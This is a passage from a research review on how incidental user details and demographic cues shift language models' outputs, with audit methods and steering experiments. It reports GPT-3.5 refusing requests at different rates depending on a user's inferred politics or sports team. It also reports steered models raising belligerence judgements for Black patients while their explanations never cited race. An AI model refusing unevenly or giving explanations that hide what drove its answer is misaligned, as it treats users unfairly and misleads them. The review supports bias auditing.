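| Condition | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Indirect | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Indirect as share of direct | 92% | 78% | 88% | 63% | 81% |

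On average, engaging with a concept multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2, compared with about 1.9 for encountering it. The indirect shift was in the stereotypical direction for 119 of the 124 concepts.

The averages combine two patterns. For female-associated concepts, the mean shift was 1.25 in the direct condition and 0.91 in the indirect condition. For male-associated concepts, it was about 0.4 in both, so walking past a hardware store had about as much effect as shopping there.

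Some of the gap between female and male concepts comes from imperfect controls. In the direct condition, even gender-neutral concepts moved Llama 3.2 3B towards "she" by 0.48. Its raw shifts were 1.27 towards "she" for female-associated concepts and 0.24 towards "he" for male-associated ones. Correcting for the neutral shift gives 0.79 and 0.72, which nearly eliminates the difference. In Qwen, the neutral shift was close to zero, so the difference remains.

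The occupation prompts have a separate problem because pronouns in the continuation can be ambiguous. For example, if the model continues one of the indirect sentences, "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse", with "She", the pronoun may refer to the friend. It would then reflect an ordinary stereotype about nurses, with no leakage to the person who mentioned the friend. The prompts about shops and sports introduce no second person, so separate results for those categories would be better evidence of leakage.

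### Profiling, presence or confusion

If models only profiled the subject, encountering a concept should have much less effect than engaging with it, since anyone might wait for a bus outside a cosmetics store. A few of the indirect sentences carry some information about the subject (people who see an online advert for a cosmetics store are probably more often women, because advertisers target women), but this is unlikely to explain an effect 81% as large as the direct one.

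The evidence shows that profiling can't be the whole explanation for leakage. Chen and colleagues go slightly further and conclude that their results rule it out as the explanation. But engaging with a concept still had a larger effect on average, and profiling could account for the difference. A model might also build profiles but attach a fact to the wrong person, such as adding Henry's koalas to Michael's profile.

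Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, found a similar effect with pronouns. They asked five models to choose "he" or "she" for a person of unknown gender, such as a mechanic who had completed a repair. In some prompts, an earlier sentence used "her" or "his" for the mechanic's customer, which gives no information about the mechanic's gender. A feminine pronoun for the customer made all five models more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic. Earlier sentences without pronouns had much less effect.

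Copying the most recent pronoun would explain some of this. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a test that allows for any such uniform shift, and found that the customer's pronoun still affected the choice in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model. They suggest that models tend to conflate the people in a text, which would fit the idea that a model attaches a profile to the wrong person.

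Their results also show how easily a measured stereotype can disappear. When the prompt had no earlier sentence, the choice of pronoun correlated significantly with human ratings of how feminine the role is in four of the five models. When an earlier sentence contained a pronoun, the correlation remained only in Llama, and only after a masculine pronoun. The prompts of Chen and colleagues are one or two sentences long, while a real conversation contains many other cues that could strengthen, cancel or obscure the effect of mentioning a cosmetics store.

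None of these experiments examined the models' activations. Next-word probabilities are outputs, so the log-odds shift doesn't show that a gender direction caused the change. Direct co-occurrence could explain many of the leaks, since texts about koalas often mention eucalyptus and texts about cosmetics often mention women. The gender experiment also tests only the first step by which a hobby could affect career advice. It shows that a concept can change the gender a model assigns to someone, but not that this gender then changes which job the model recommends.

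### Animal stories and the male default

Gender associations also extend to nonhuman characters. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere. They varied the animal and the destination and collected 23,800 stories. The models used "it" or repeated the animal's name in 57.2% of the stories, and made the animal masculine in 40.6% and feminine in 2.2%. Of the animals given a gender, 95% were masculine.

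This could be spillover from stereotypes about people, but a simpler explanation is a male default, where models tend to write "he" whenever the gender is unknown. A default would lower the share of feminine characters everywhere, while spillover would make the share depend on the cue. Finkley and colleagues included a kitchen as a destination because kitchens are associated with women.

| Destination | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
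|---|---|---|---|
| River | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| Farm | 45.2% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Kitchen | 40.0% | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Store | 45.8% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

The feminine share was smaller with the kitchen setting than with the river or the farm, which is evidence that the model was following a default rather than picking up associations from the setting.

The choice of animal made a much larger difference. More than half of the feminine characters were cats, and the published percentages imply that about 44% of cats with a gender were feminine, compared with under 1% of dogs. A default alone can't explain that gap. However, the animal is the character itself, not an irrelevant detail, so the gap shows an ordinary association between cats and femininity applied to a non-human subject.

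People make similar associations, but less strongly. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people continued the river version of the story. When they gave the animal a gender, it was masculine about 75% of the time, compared with 92% when models continued the same version. The feminine share was about 34% for cats and 22% for dogs, a much smaller gap than in the models' stories.

A strong default can also hide spillover when a study reports only percentages. If 5% of gendered characters are feminine, a cue that doubles the odds raises the share to just 9.5%. Starting from 50%, the same cue would raise it to 67%. The change in log-odds is the same in both cases. Log-odds don't reveal a hidden increase in the kitchen result, because the odds of a feminine character were lower in the kitchen than on the farm.

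The default can't explain the main result of Chen and colleagues either, which is that female answers rose from 14.2% with the control prompts to 34.8% with the concept prompts. The default affects both sets of prompts equally, and is probably one reason why the control figure is so low.

Evidence from models that read images suggests that a male default can override a female association inside the model. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe the pictures, but when asked to guess it, all four answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. The pictures may partly explain the result, because they came from an image generator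 that could have given the figures a masculine build.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the activations for each part of a picture with the embeddings of male and female words. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the activations were closer to the female words even though the models answered "male", so testing only the answers would have missed the female association. Averaged over the models, the female association was strongest in the middle-to-late layers and weakened before the output, while the male association grew from the early layers to the last.

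## Testing whether a user's incidental details change advice and decisions

An auditor has to separate the effect of an incidental detail, such as a hobby, from the effect of rewording alone to find out whether the detail changes the advice a user receives.

### The audit procedure

An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. Fix the request, such as a question about what salary to ask for, along with the job, the city and everything else that should affect the answer.
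2. Write versions that differ only in one incidental detail, such as a stored note that the user likes boxing or dance, and one version without the detail.
3. Write control versions that change the wording but not the meaning, and that change about as much text as the detail does.
4. Repeat this for many different requests, and run each version several times.
5. Compare how far the answers move with the detail and with the rewording, and test whether the difference exceeds chance.
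6. Check whether the answers move in the direction that the stereotype predicts.

Yang, Levy and colleagues show in *Compared to What?* (2026) why the reworded controls matter. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. Without the paraphrases, the gender-swap result would have looked like evidence of bias.

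The amount of rewording also affects how many answers change. On one set of questions, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 6% of a small Llama model's answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. A heavily reworded control could therefore hide a real effect of a one-word cue, and a lightly reworded one could exaggerate the effect of a long cue.

Yang and colleagues then rechecked a published finding that a patient's gender and writing style affect models' medical advice. Only 5 of their 120 tests found an effect larger than that of paraphrasing. All five involved expressive language, such as exclamations, rather than gender. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing, so repeated runs were not an adequate control.

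These null results don't prove that gender has no effect. The test used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning, which makes a gender effect harder to detect. Comparing the sizes of changes also ignores their direction. A stereotype pushes answers the same way each time, while the effects of rewording go both ways and largely cancel out over many questions.

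Suppose rewording a question typically moves a model's salary advice up or down by $5,000, and mentioning a hobby always adds $500. On a single question, this variation hides the hobby's effect. Averaged over 1,000 questions, the variation shrinks to about $160 ($5,000 / √1,000), so the $500 effect is easy to detect.

Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the subject of a biography female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The model was usually so confident that this rarely changed its answer, and the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Counting only changed answers would have made the model look almost unbiased.

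### Measuring wording noise in recommendations

Almost any edit to a prompt changes part of a list of films, so counting changed answers doesn't work for such lists. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) measured how much of the list changes and subtracted the amount that comes from wording alone.

Gan and Dong gave three models 25 films or songs from a real user's history and asked for recommendations. One version of the prompt added a sentence about the user's gender, age or both, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Three control versions reworded the instruction without mentioning identity. They compared each list of 20 recommendations with the list from the original prompt.

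Their measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), gives more weight to items near the top. Let A(d) be the share of items that the top d places of two lists have in common. For lists of K items,

RBO = [(1 − p)/p] × [A(1)p + A(2)p² + … + A(K)pᴷ] + A(K)pᴷ

Gan and Dong set p to 0.9, so each further place counts 10% less than the one before. Drift is 1 − RBO, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. For example, the lists "A, B, C" and "A, C, D" share all of the top one, half of the top two and two-thirds of the top three, which gives an RBO of 0.685 and a drift of 0.315.

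The final column of the table subtracts the average drift from rewording from the average drift with an identity cue.

| Data and model | Rewording | Identity cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.076 |
| Films, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.062 |
| Films, Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.070 |
| Music, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.027 |
| Music, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.033 |
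| Music, Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.049 |

Rewording alone produced 87% to 96% as much drift as the identity cue. Without controls, an auditor would have reported a drift of more than 0.5 and attributed all of it to gender and age.

Drift doesn't show whether the new items fit a stereotype, so Gan and Dong added a second measure, SliceShift. They scored each item's popularity among users in the group and among all users, giving the most popular item in each case a score of 1. A film that scores 0.55 among women and 0.45 among all users has an excess of 0.10. SliceShift is the average excess in the list with the cue minus the average excess in the list without it. It ranged from 0.055 to 0.068 across all models and datasets, so the lists moved towards items that are more popular in the named group than among users overall.

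The study has two limits as a test of spillover. It states the user's gender outright, so it tests what a model does with a known gender, not whether the model infers one from a hobby. An auditor could replace the sentence about gender with "The user enjoys dance" and keep the rest of the design. Also, the cue adds a new sentence, while the controls only reword an existing one. Adding a neutral sentence, such as one about the type of account, would be a closer match.

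### Football fans and refusals

In an early study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested whether a more incidental cue, the user's favourite American football team, changed which requests GPT-3.5 refused. Each simulated user introduced themselves and then made a request that the model sometimes refused. Some requests were for an argument for a left-wing or right-wing position, and others were for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests.

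Li and colleagues first tested users who stated their politics. GPT-3.5 refused right-wing requests from 44% of conservatives and 76% of liberals, and left-wing requests from 68% of conservatives and 40% of liberals. These patterns gave them a scale for other users, which they called guardrail conservatism (guardrails are the restrictions that make a chatbot refuse). The calculation has three steps:

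1. List how often the model refuses each request from a given user.
2. Correlate this list with the average list for conservatives, and separately with the average list for liberals.
3. Subtract the correlation with liberals from the correlation with conservatives, and average the result over the users in the group.

If the refusals a fan receives correlate at 0.5 with those conservatives receive and at 0.6 with those liberals receive, the score is −0.1. A correlation depends on the pattern of refusals, not their number, so a user doesn't appear more conservative just because the model refuses them more often across all requests.

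Across the 32 teams, guardrail conservatism had a correlation of 0.42 with how Republican the team's real fans were (p = 0.02, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.08 to 0.67). This suggests that GPT-3.5 inferred a user's politics from their team, but the fans' politics accounted for only about 18% of the variation in guardrail conservatism between teams.

Some differences between teams had little to do with politics. GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans on all three kinds of request, by 5 to 10 percentage points. If it had been treating Chargers fans as liberal, it would have refused their left-wing requests less often.

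Details other than the user's team may also have affected refusals. GPT-3.5 wrote five introductions for fans of each team, and these included other information, such as where the fan grew up. Separate sets of introductions for the same racial group produced different refusal rates for requests for restricted information, though not for political requests. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which made the test more sensitive but means the refusal rates don't represent ordinary use. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the study doesn't show whether the effect it found occurs in current models.

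Chatbots with a memory can carry details from one conversation into later ones. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, stored opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes in ChatGPT, then asked eight questions on other topics in new conversations. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the user with Republican-leaning opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the user with Democratic-leaning opinions. The study was small and relied on the researchers' reading of the answers. It also used opinions on topics such as abortion, which are much stronger evidence of someone's politics than the football team they support.

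### Salary advice and book suggestions

In a small, informal study in 2026, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 made strong inferences about users but changed their answers based on them only for some kinds of question. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several messages, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about what salary to ask for. The tester asked the model to estimate the user's current income only after that.

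Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, roughly a tenfold difference. Its salary advice was about $147,500 and $145,000 respectively, about a 2% difference. Claude showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but named Aspen and boarding school as cues.

Names had a similarly limited effect. In fiction, the models gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000, but when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both.

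Style had more effect on questions of taste. The models recommended more romance novels when a book request began with "hii" and a smiling emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers when the request was blunt. Their travel suggestions emphasised safety and wellness for users with a feminine style, and adventure and nightlife for users with a masculine style. The models described the writer of the emoji message as probably a woman, but they could also have recommended lighter books because the message was playful, without inferring the writer's gender.

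One possible explanation is that developers train models not to use demographics where this would look like discrimination, but allow it where it looks like personalisation. The study is too small to establish this. It used few prompts and reported no reworded controls, so the $2,500 difference in salary advice could be noise. Asking for an income estimate after the advice also doesn't show that the model had formed one beforehand. Models don't reliably ignore demographic associations in career questions either, since GPT-5's choice between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one shifted with the user's sport.

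A much larger study also found small effects on salary advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested three open models by adding salary questions to the end of the same real conversations they used for their probes. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap between the two most different groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Advice differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, and the conversation's topic predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did.

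The $20,000 and the $360 are not directly comparable, because the most extreme pair among thousands of conversations will always differ more than two averages do. Group averages can also hide spillover. If liking dance lowers a model's salary advice and liking boxing raises it, the averages for women and men each combine both effects. An audit of incidental details therefore has to compare users by the detail they mentioned as well as by group.

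### Exaggerated demographics in simulated surveys

Demographics have far larger effects when a model answers a survey on someone else's behalf. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, where political views explained 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks but up to 67% in the models' answers, Chen and colleagues measured the exaggeration with eta-squared:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

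The measure is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if knowing someone's group is enough to know their answer. Chen and colleagues subtract the value for real people from the value for the model and call the difference the stereotyping index. For the banks, the index is about 0.65.

The index was positive for most questions and groups, and more capable models did no better than smaller ones. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but the gap was 74 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. Cramér's V, a measure that doesn't treat answers as numbers, also showed exaggeration.

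Part of the exaggeration may come from asking the model for a single answer. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 55% of the first and 45% of the second would answer "yes". The true η² is 0.01. A model that always gives each group's more common answer will answer "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second, so its η² is 1. But the index was also positive when Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for each possible answer, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

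The contrast with salary advice has several likely causes. In the survey task, the model had only demographics to use, because the prompt limited it to predicting the answer "based only on this profile". A salary question includes the job, the city and the user's experience, so the model can answer it without using the user's demographics. Training against discrimination may also affect advice to a user more than a prediction about a survey respondent.

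The measures also differ. Eta-squared (η²) compares the gap between groups with the spread within them, so it can be high even when the gap is tiny. If a model recommended $100,000 to every woman and $100,300 to every man, η² would be 1. A study would need to use the same measure for both tasks to find out how much the type of task matters.

Minor changes to the prompt also affect answers in simulated surveys. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10% of the Claude models' answers to the US questions changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they reran the same prompt.

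### When cues for the same group disagree

Auditors often use one kind of cue, such as names, to draw conclusions about how a model treats a whole group. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether such conclusions depend on the cue, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race and gender through names, past conversations and stated identities, and race also through dialect.

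In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues showed significant bias in opposite directions, for both race and gender. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the direction shown by most cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six types of cue, including names, stated identities and conversation histories, and also found that the choice of cue changes the conclusions.

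The kind of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. Changes in the answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 with the same kind of cue, while changes for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of cues.

One reason is that some cues barely signal the group. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race from each cue. The table shows how often the models identified Black users as Black. The ranges for names cover three lists of names.

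| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Names | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Past conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

Cues also change other features of the prompt. Rewriting a request in African American English changes its grammar and lowers its measured reading level, while adding a past conversation makes the prompt longer and raises its reading level. Reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. A third model, OLMo2, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger differences in its answers than in the other two models' answers. A cue can therefore lead to worse or better advice for a group even if the model has not inferred that the user belongs to it.

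A hobby can also suggest several things about a user at once. Boxing, for example, can suggest gender, class, age and fitness. An auditor can separate these by choosing several hobbies that share one association but differ in the others. Golf and boxing are both associated with men, but golf suggests more money. If both move career advice towards stereotypically male jobs, gender is a more likely explanation than class, but if they move it in opposite directions, class or another signal is probably involved.

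### Preferences about content

Models can also treat groups unequally because they select certain kinds of content more often. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly pick 10 posts out of 100 to recommend. The posts came from 1,000 Twitter users who had reported their demographics in a survey. In the main test, the models saw only the text of the posts.

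The models strongly preferred posts about news and social issues. Such posts made up 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over. A model with this preference will favour older authors even if it has inferred nothing about their age. Authors aged 65 and over were overrepresented among the recommended posts by 3.5 percentage points.

To estimate how much of the inequality came from content, Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, sentiment and other features of the text. These controls weakened the typical link between an author's demographics and the model's choices by about a third, and 25 of the 78 links that had been significant no longer were. When the models already had the text and information about each post's popularity, telling them the author's demographics changed their recommendations little.

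The controls cannot capture everything about a text, so the remaining two-thirds is not a measure of demographic inference. The controls can also remove too much. If a model infers an author's age from the topic and then favours older authors, controlling for topic hides part of that effect.

When a model giving career advice recommends carpentry to a boxer, it may have inferred that the boxer is a man, or it may have matched one physical activity with another. An auditor can test this by stating the user's gender and then varying the hobby. If women who box and women who dance still get different advice, the hobby affects the advice even when the model doesn't have to infer gender. If the difference disappears, inferred gender is the more likely explanation. The test isn't conclusive, because stating a gender might also make the model rely less on stereotypes in general.

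### When step-by-step reasoning helps

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which can reduce stereotyped associations. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 stereotypes with a word-association task. In one version, the model assigned words about careers and families to a man's or a woman's name, such as Ben or Julia. A score of 1 means every choice matched the stereotype, and 0 means the choices showed no overall lean.

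| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores for Claude and the OpenAI models but had no significant effect on Gemini or Llama. The Claude result is stronger evidence than the OpenAI one because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The OpenAI result compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

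The effect was largest for associations between race and guilt and between gender and careers, and close to zero for associations with skin tone and body weight. Associations unrelated to social groups did not weaken. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets models apply the values their developers trained into them. If so, reasoning should help most when the model recognises a question as socially sensitive, which it may not do when a user mentions a hobby in passing.

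Apsel and Jones tested associations rather than advice, so their results don't show that reasoning reduces spillover in recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues turned reasoning off in their tests of salary advice to save computing costs. An audit should use the reasoning setting that real users have, and running it both with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning makes a difference.

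## Testing whether the geometry causes the change in output

An audit can show that mentioning a hobby changes a model's advice, but not that a shared gender direction causes the change. Steering experiments can test whether overlapping directions affect the answers.

### The steering test

The test has five steps:

1. Build a direction for each of several scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard.
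2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of directions.
3. Ask the model to place a set of words on every scale, and record the probability of each answer.
4. Move the words' vectors along one direction and ask the same questions again.
5. Plot the change on each of the other scales against the cosine similarity between the two directions.

If the overlap between directions affects the answers, pairs with larger cosines will show larger changes; otherwise, the changes will be unrelated to the cosines.

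In their 2025 study of language model embeddings, Kozlowski and colleagues ran this test with 301 words and 28 scales. The words and scales came from a survey of 1,750 people in the US, about 24 of whom rated each word on each scale. They built each direction from ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". They mainly used three Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

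The embeddings matched the survey in two ways. Words' projections on a scale's direction correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relationships between scales also matched. People tend to rate soft things as kind, for example, so the soft–hard and kind–cruel ratings correlate across words. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the cosines between the scales' directions correlated with these survey correlations at 0.76. Many of the cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3.

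Because the scales overlap, a few dimensions summarise much of what they measure. Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' projections on the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that three dimensions (good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive) summarise people's ratings in the same way. The Gemma models' first and third components resembled good–bad and active–passive, but the second ran from plain to vivid rather than weak to strong.

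For the intervention, Kozlowski and colleagues asked the model whether it associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They then moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked again. They used all ten pairs of opposites for each scale and put each pair in both orders, so that the result would not depend on one wording.

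Each move was 0.35 times as long as the word's vector, and the researchers then rescaled the vector to its original length. Suppose a word's vector has length 1 and is at right angles to both f, the direction from ugly to beautiful, and g, the direction from cruel to kind. Let cos(f, g) be 0.3. Adding 0.35f gives a vector of length √(1 + 0.35²) = 1.06, so after rescaling:

projection on f = 0.35 / 1.06 = 0.33

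projection on g = (0.35 × 0.3) / 1.06 = 0.10

The word's projections onto "beautiful" and "kind" both started at zero. It has moved 0.33 towards "beautiful" and 0.10 towards "kind", although nobody steered it towards "kind". The vector has turned by only about 19 degrees, so the model can still recognise the word.

The experiment tested whether steering the model on one scale would also change its answers on other scales, and it did. This off-target effect increased roughly linearly with the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest Gemma model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. The effect was smaller in the two larger models, but its relationship to the cosine was still clear.

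### From general scales to social groups

Embeddings are only a model's input, and later layers could correct for the overlap. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore repeated the test on activations in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They steered only the activations for the word the model was rating, not those at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer, so the steering could change the answer only by changing how the model represented the word. The off-target effects again followed the cosines.

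These effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion one. But the larger model was harder to steer in general, and steering had about ten times less effect even on the target scale. The smaller effects therefore don't necessarily mean that larger models keep their scales more separate.

*Stories in Space* (2026) found a similar pattern with different concepts. The effect of steering one concept on a model's judgement of another correlated with their distance in a map of the model's concepts. The correlation was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes.

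Steering can show what effects a direction is able to produce, but it adds something to the activations that an ordinary prompt might never put there. Removing a direction is a better test of what it does in normal use. *Value Entanglement* (2026) removed the direction for moral value from a Qwen model's activations. The correlation between the model's ratings of economic value and the correct values rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, while ratings on scales unrelated to value did not change. Apparently, the model had already been confusing what is morally good with what is expensive.

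None of these experiments tests whether a cue about a social group changes advice. Kozlowski and colleagues report the results for all pairs of scales together, and their examples are general ones such as kind–cruel. They also dropped the liberal–conservative scale because its ratings varied too much. The same arithmetic applies to a gender direction, so it is reasonable to predict spillover from it. But the effect on answers could be weaker for gender, because developers train models to avoid demographic stereotypes and have no reason to train away the association between softness and kindness.

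### Reducing the overlap

Whitening is one way to reduce off-target effects. It multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2) so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate measures how good a thing is and the second measures something unrelated. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and the words' standard deviation is 2 on the first and 1 on the second, whitening divides the first coordinate by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

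| Direction | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| hard to soft | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| cruel to kind | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Cosine between them | 0.6 | 0 |

The two scales overlapped because both partly measure goodness, which varies a lot between words. After whitening, moving a word towards "soft" no longer moves it towards "kind".

The drawback of whitening is that it can remove associations people actually hold, such as seeing soft things as kinder. In the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, whitening lowered the embeddings' agreement with human ratings by about 20%, which would reduce a correlation of 0.50 to 0.40.

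Whether the loss matters depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know if a model links nursing with women should not whiten the space first, because that could hide the link. A developer who wants to change one attribute without affecting others may accept some loss of accuracy. Agreement with people is not always desirable, since people hold stereotypes, but whitening can't separate a stereotype from ordinary knowledge, so it weakens both.

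*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) corrects the steering vector without changing the space. If cos(f, g) is 0.3, adding 1.10f − 0.33g moves a vector by 1 along f and by 0 along g. With a cosine of 0.8, the same result requires 2.78f − 2.22g. This combined vector is about 1.7 times as long as f, so it is likely to disturb the model more in other ways. The correction is exact for projections, but the text a model generates doesn't depend on them linearly.

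### Anthropic's feature-steering study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports an early test on social and political attributes, using Claude 3 Sonnet. The test relied on a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it according to the texts in which it is active. Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time, and measured the effects on multiple-choice tests.

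The table shows the change in the model's answers as the steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive.

| Feature | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of gender bias | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Awareness of gender bias | Age bias score | +13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |

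The gender feature affected age bias at least as much as gender bias, and the abortion feature affected answers about immigration far more than the immigration feature did. Opinions on abortion and immigration are correlated in US politics, which may be why the model links them.

The link also appears without steering. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024), the model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when prompted to generally support abortion rights, and 51% when prompted to generally oppose abortion. But the pattern was not consistent, since the rate was 41% when the model was prompted to *strongly* support abortion rights.

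Anthropic did not compare the size of these effects with the cosines between the features, so the study shows that off-target effects happen but not that the geometry explains them. The estimates are also noisy because they use ten answers per question. With 29 features and many measures, a few large changes could occur by chance.

Side effects can also differ between models, so an auditor can't assume that those found in one model will occur in another. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered models to stop contradicting the text they were given. This made a Gemma model's political answers more left-leaning and a Llama model's more right-leaning.

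### Why a feature's label doesn't predict its effect

Steering towards "awareness of gender bias" increased gender bias, despite the feature's label. The label describes only the texts that activate the feature. Earlier layers determine which texts do so, but the effect of steering depends on how later layers use the feature. Texts that discuss gender bias often describe stereotypes to criticise them, so strengthening the feature may make the model bring up gender more often.

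*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly track the input from features that mainly affect the output, and steers with the second kind. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions women could be of the first kind and have almost no effect on career advice.

The effect of a feature can also depend on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from a Gemma model's activations in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few features changed the scores in the same way each time. Features linked to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects than features that help the model copy a word or follow a rule from the prompt. The effect of a copying feature depends on the word being copied. Similarly, a gender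 feature could favour "she" in a story and have no effect on the answer to a question about salaries.

The geometry still helps to predict side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026), simple statistics calculated before steering predicted which of 300 features in each of four models would have consistent effects and few side effects. The most useful statistic varied by model. In GPT-2 it was how many other features pointed in similar directions, while for side effects in Pythia-70M it was how strongly the feature directly affected the output words. Cosines can therefore help to choose which pairs of attributes to test, but the tests are still necessary.

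### A race feature in medical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) give the clearest demographic example. They searched two small Gemma models for features that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature was active on "Black" and "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds.

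They then steered the models with this feature and asked them whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Steering with a feature for white patients changed the share by only −1 and 9 points, although it made the models describe most patients as white, so the increase was not just a result of disturbing the activations. After steering, none of the models' explanations for their answers mentioned race as a reason.

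The prompt told the model to state the patient's race before answering, so the steering may have made the model write "African American", and those words may then have influenced its answer. The model's assessment depended on race either way, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came directly from the feature.

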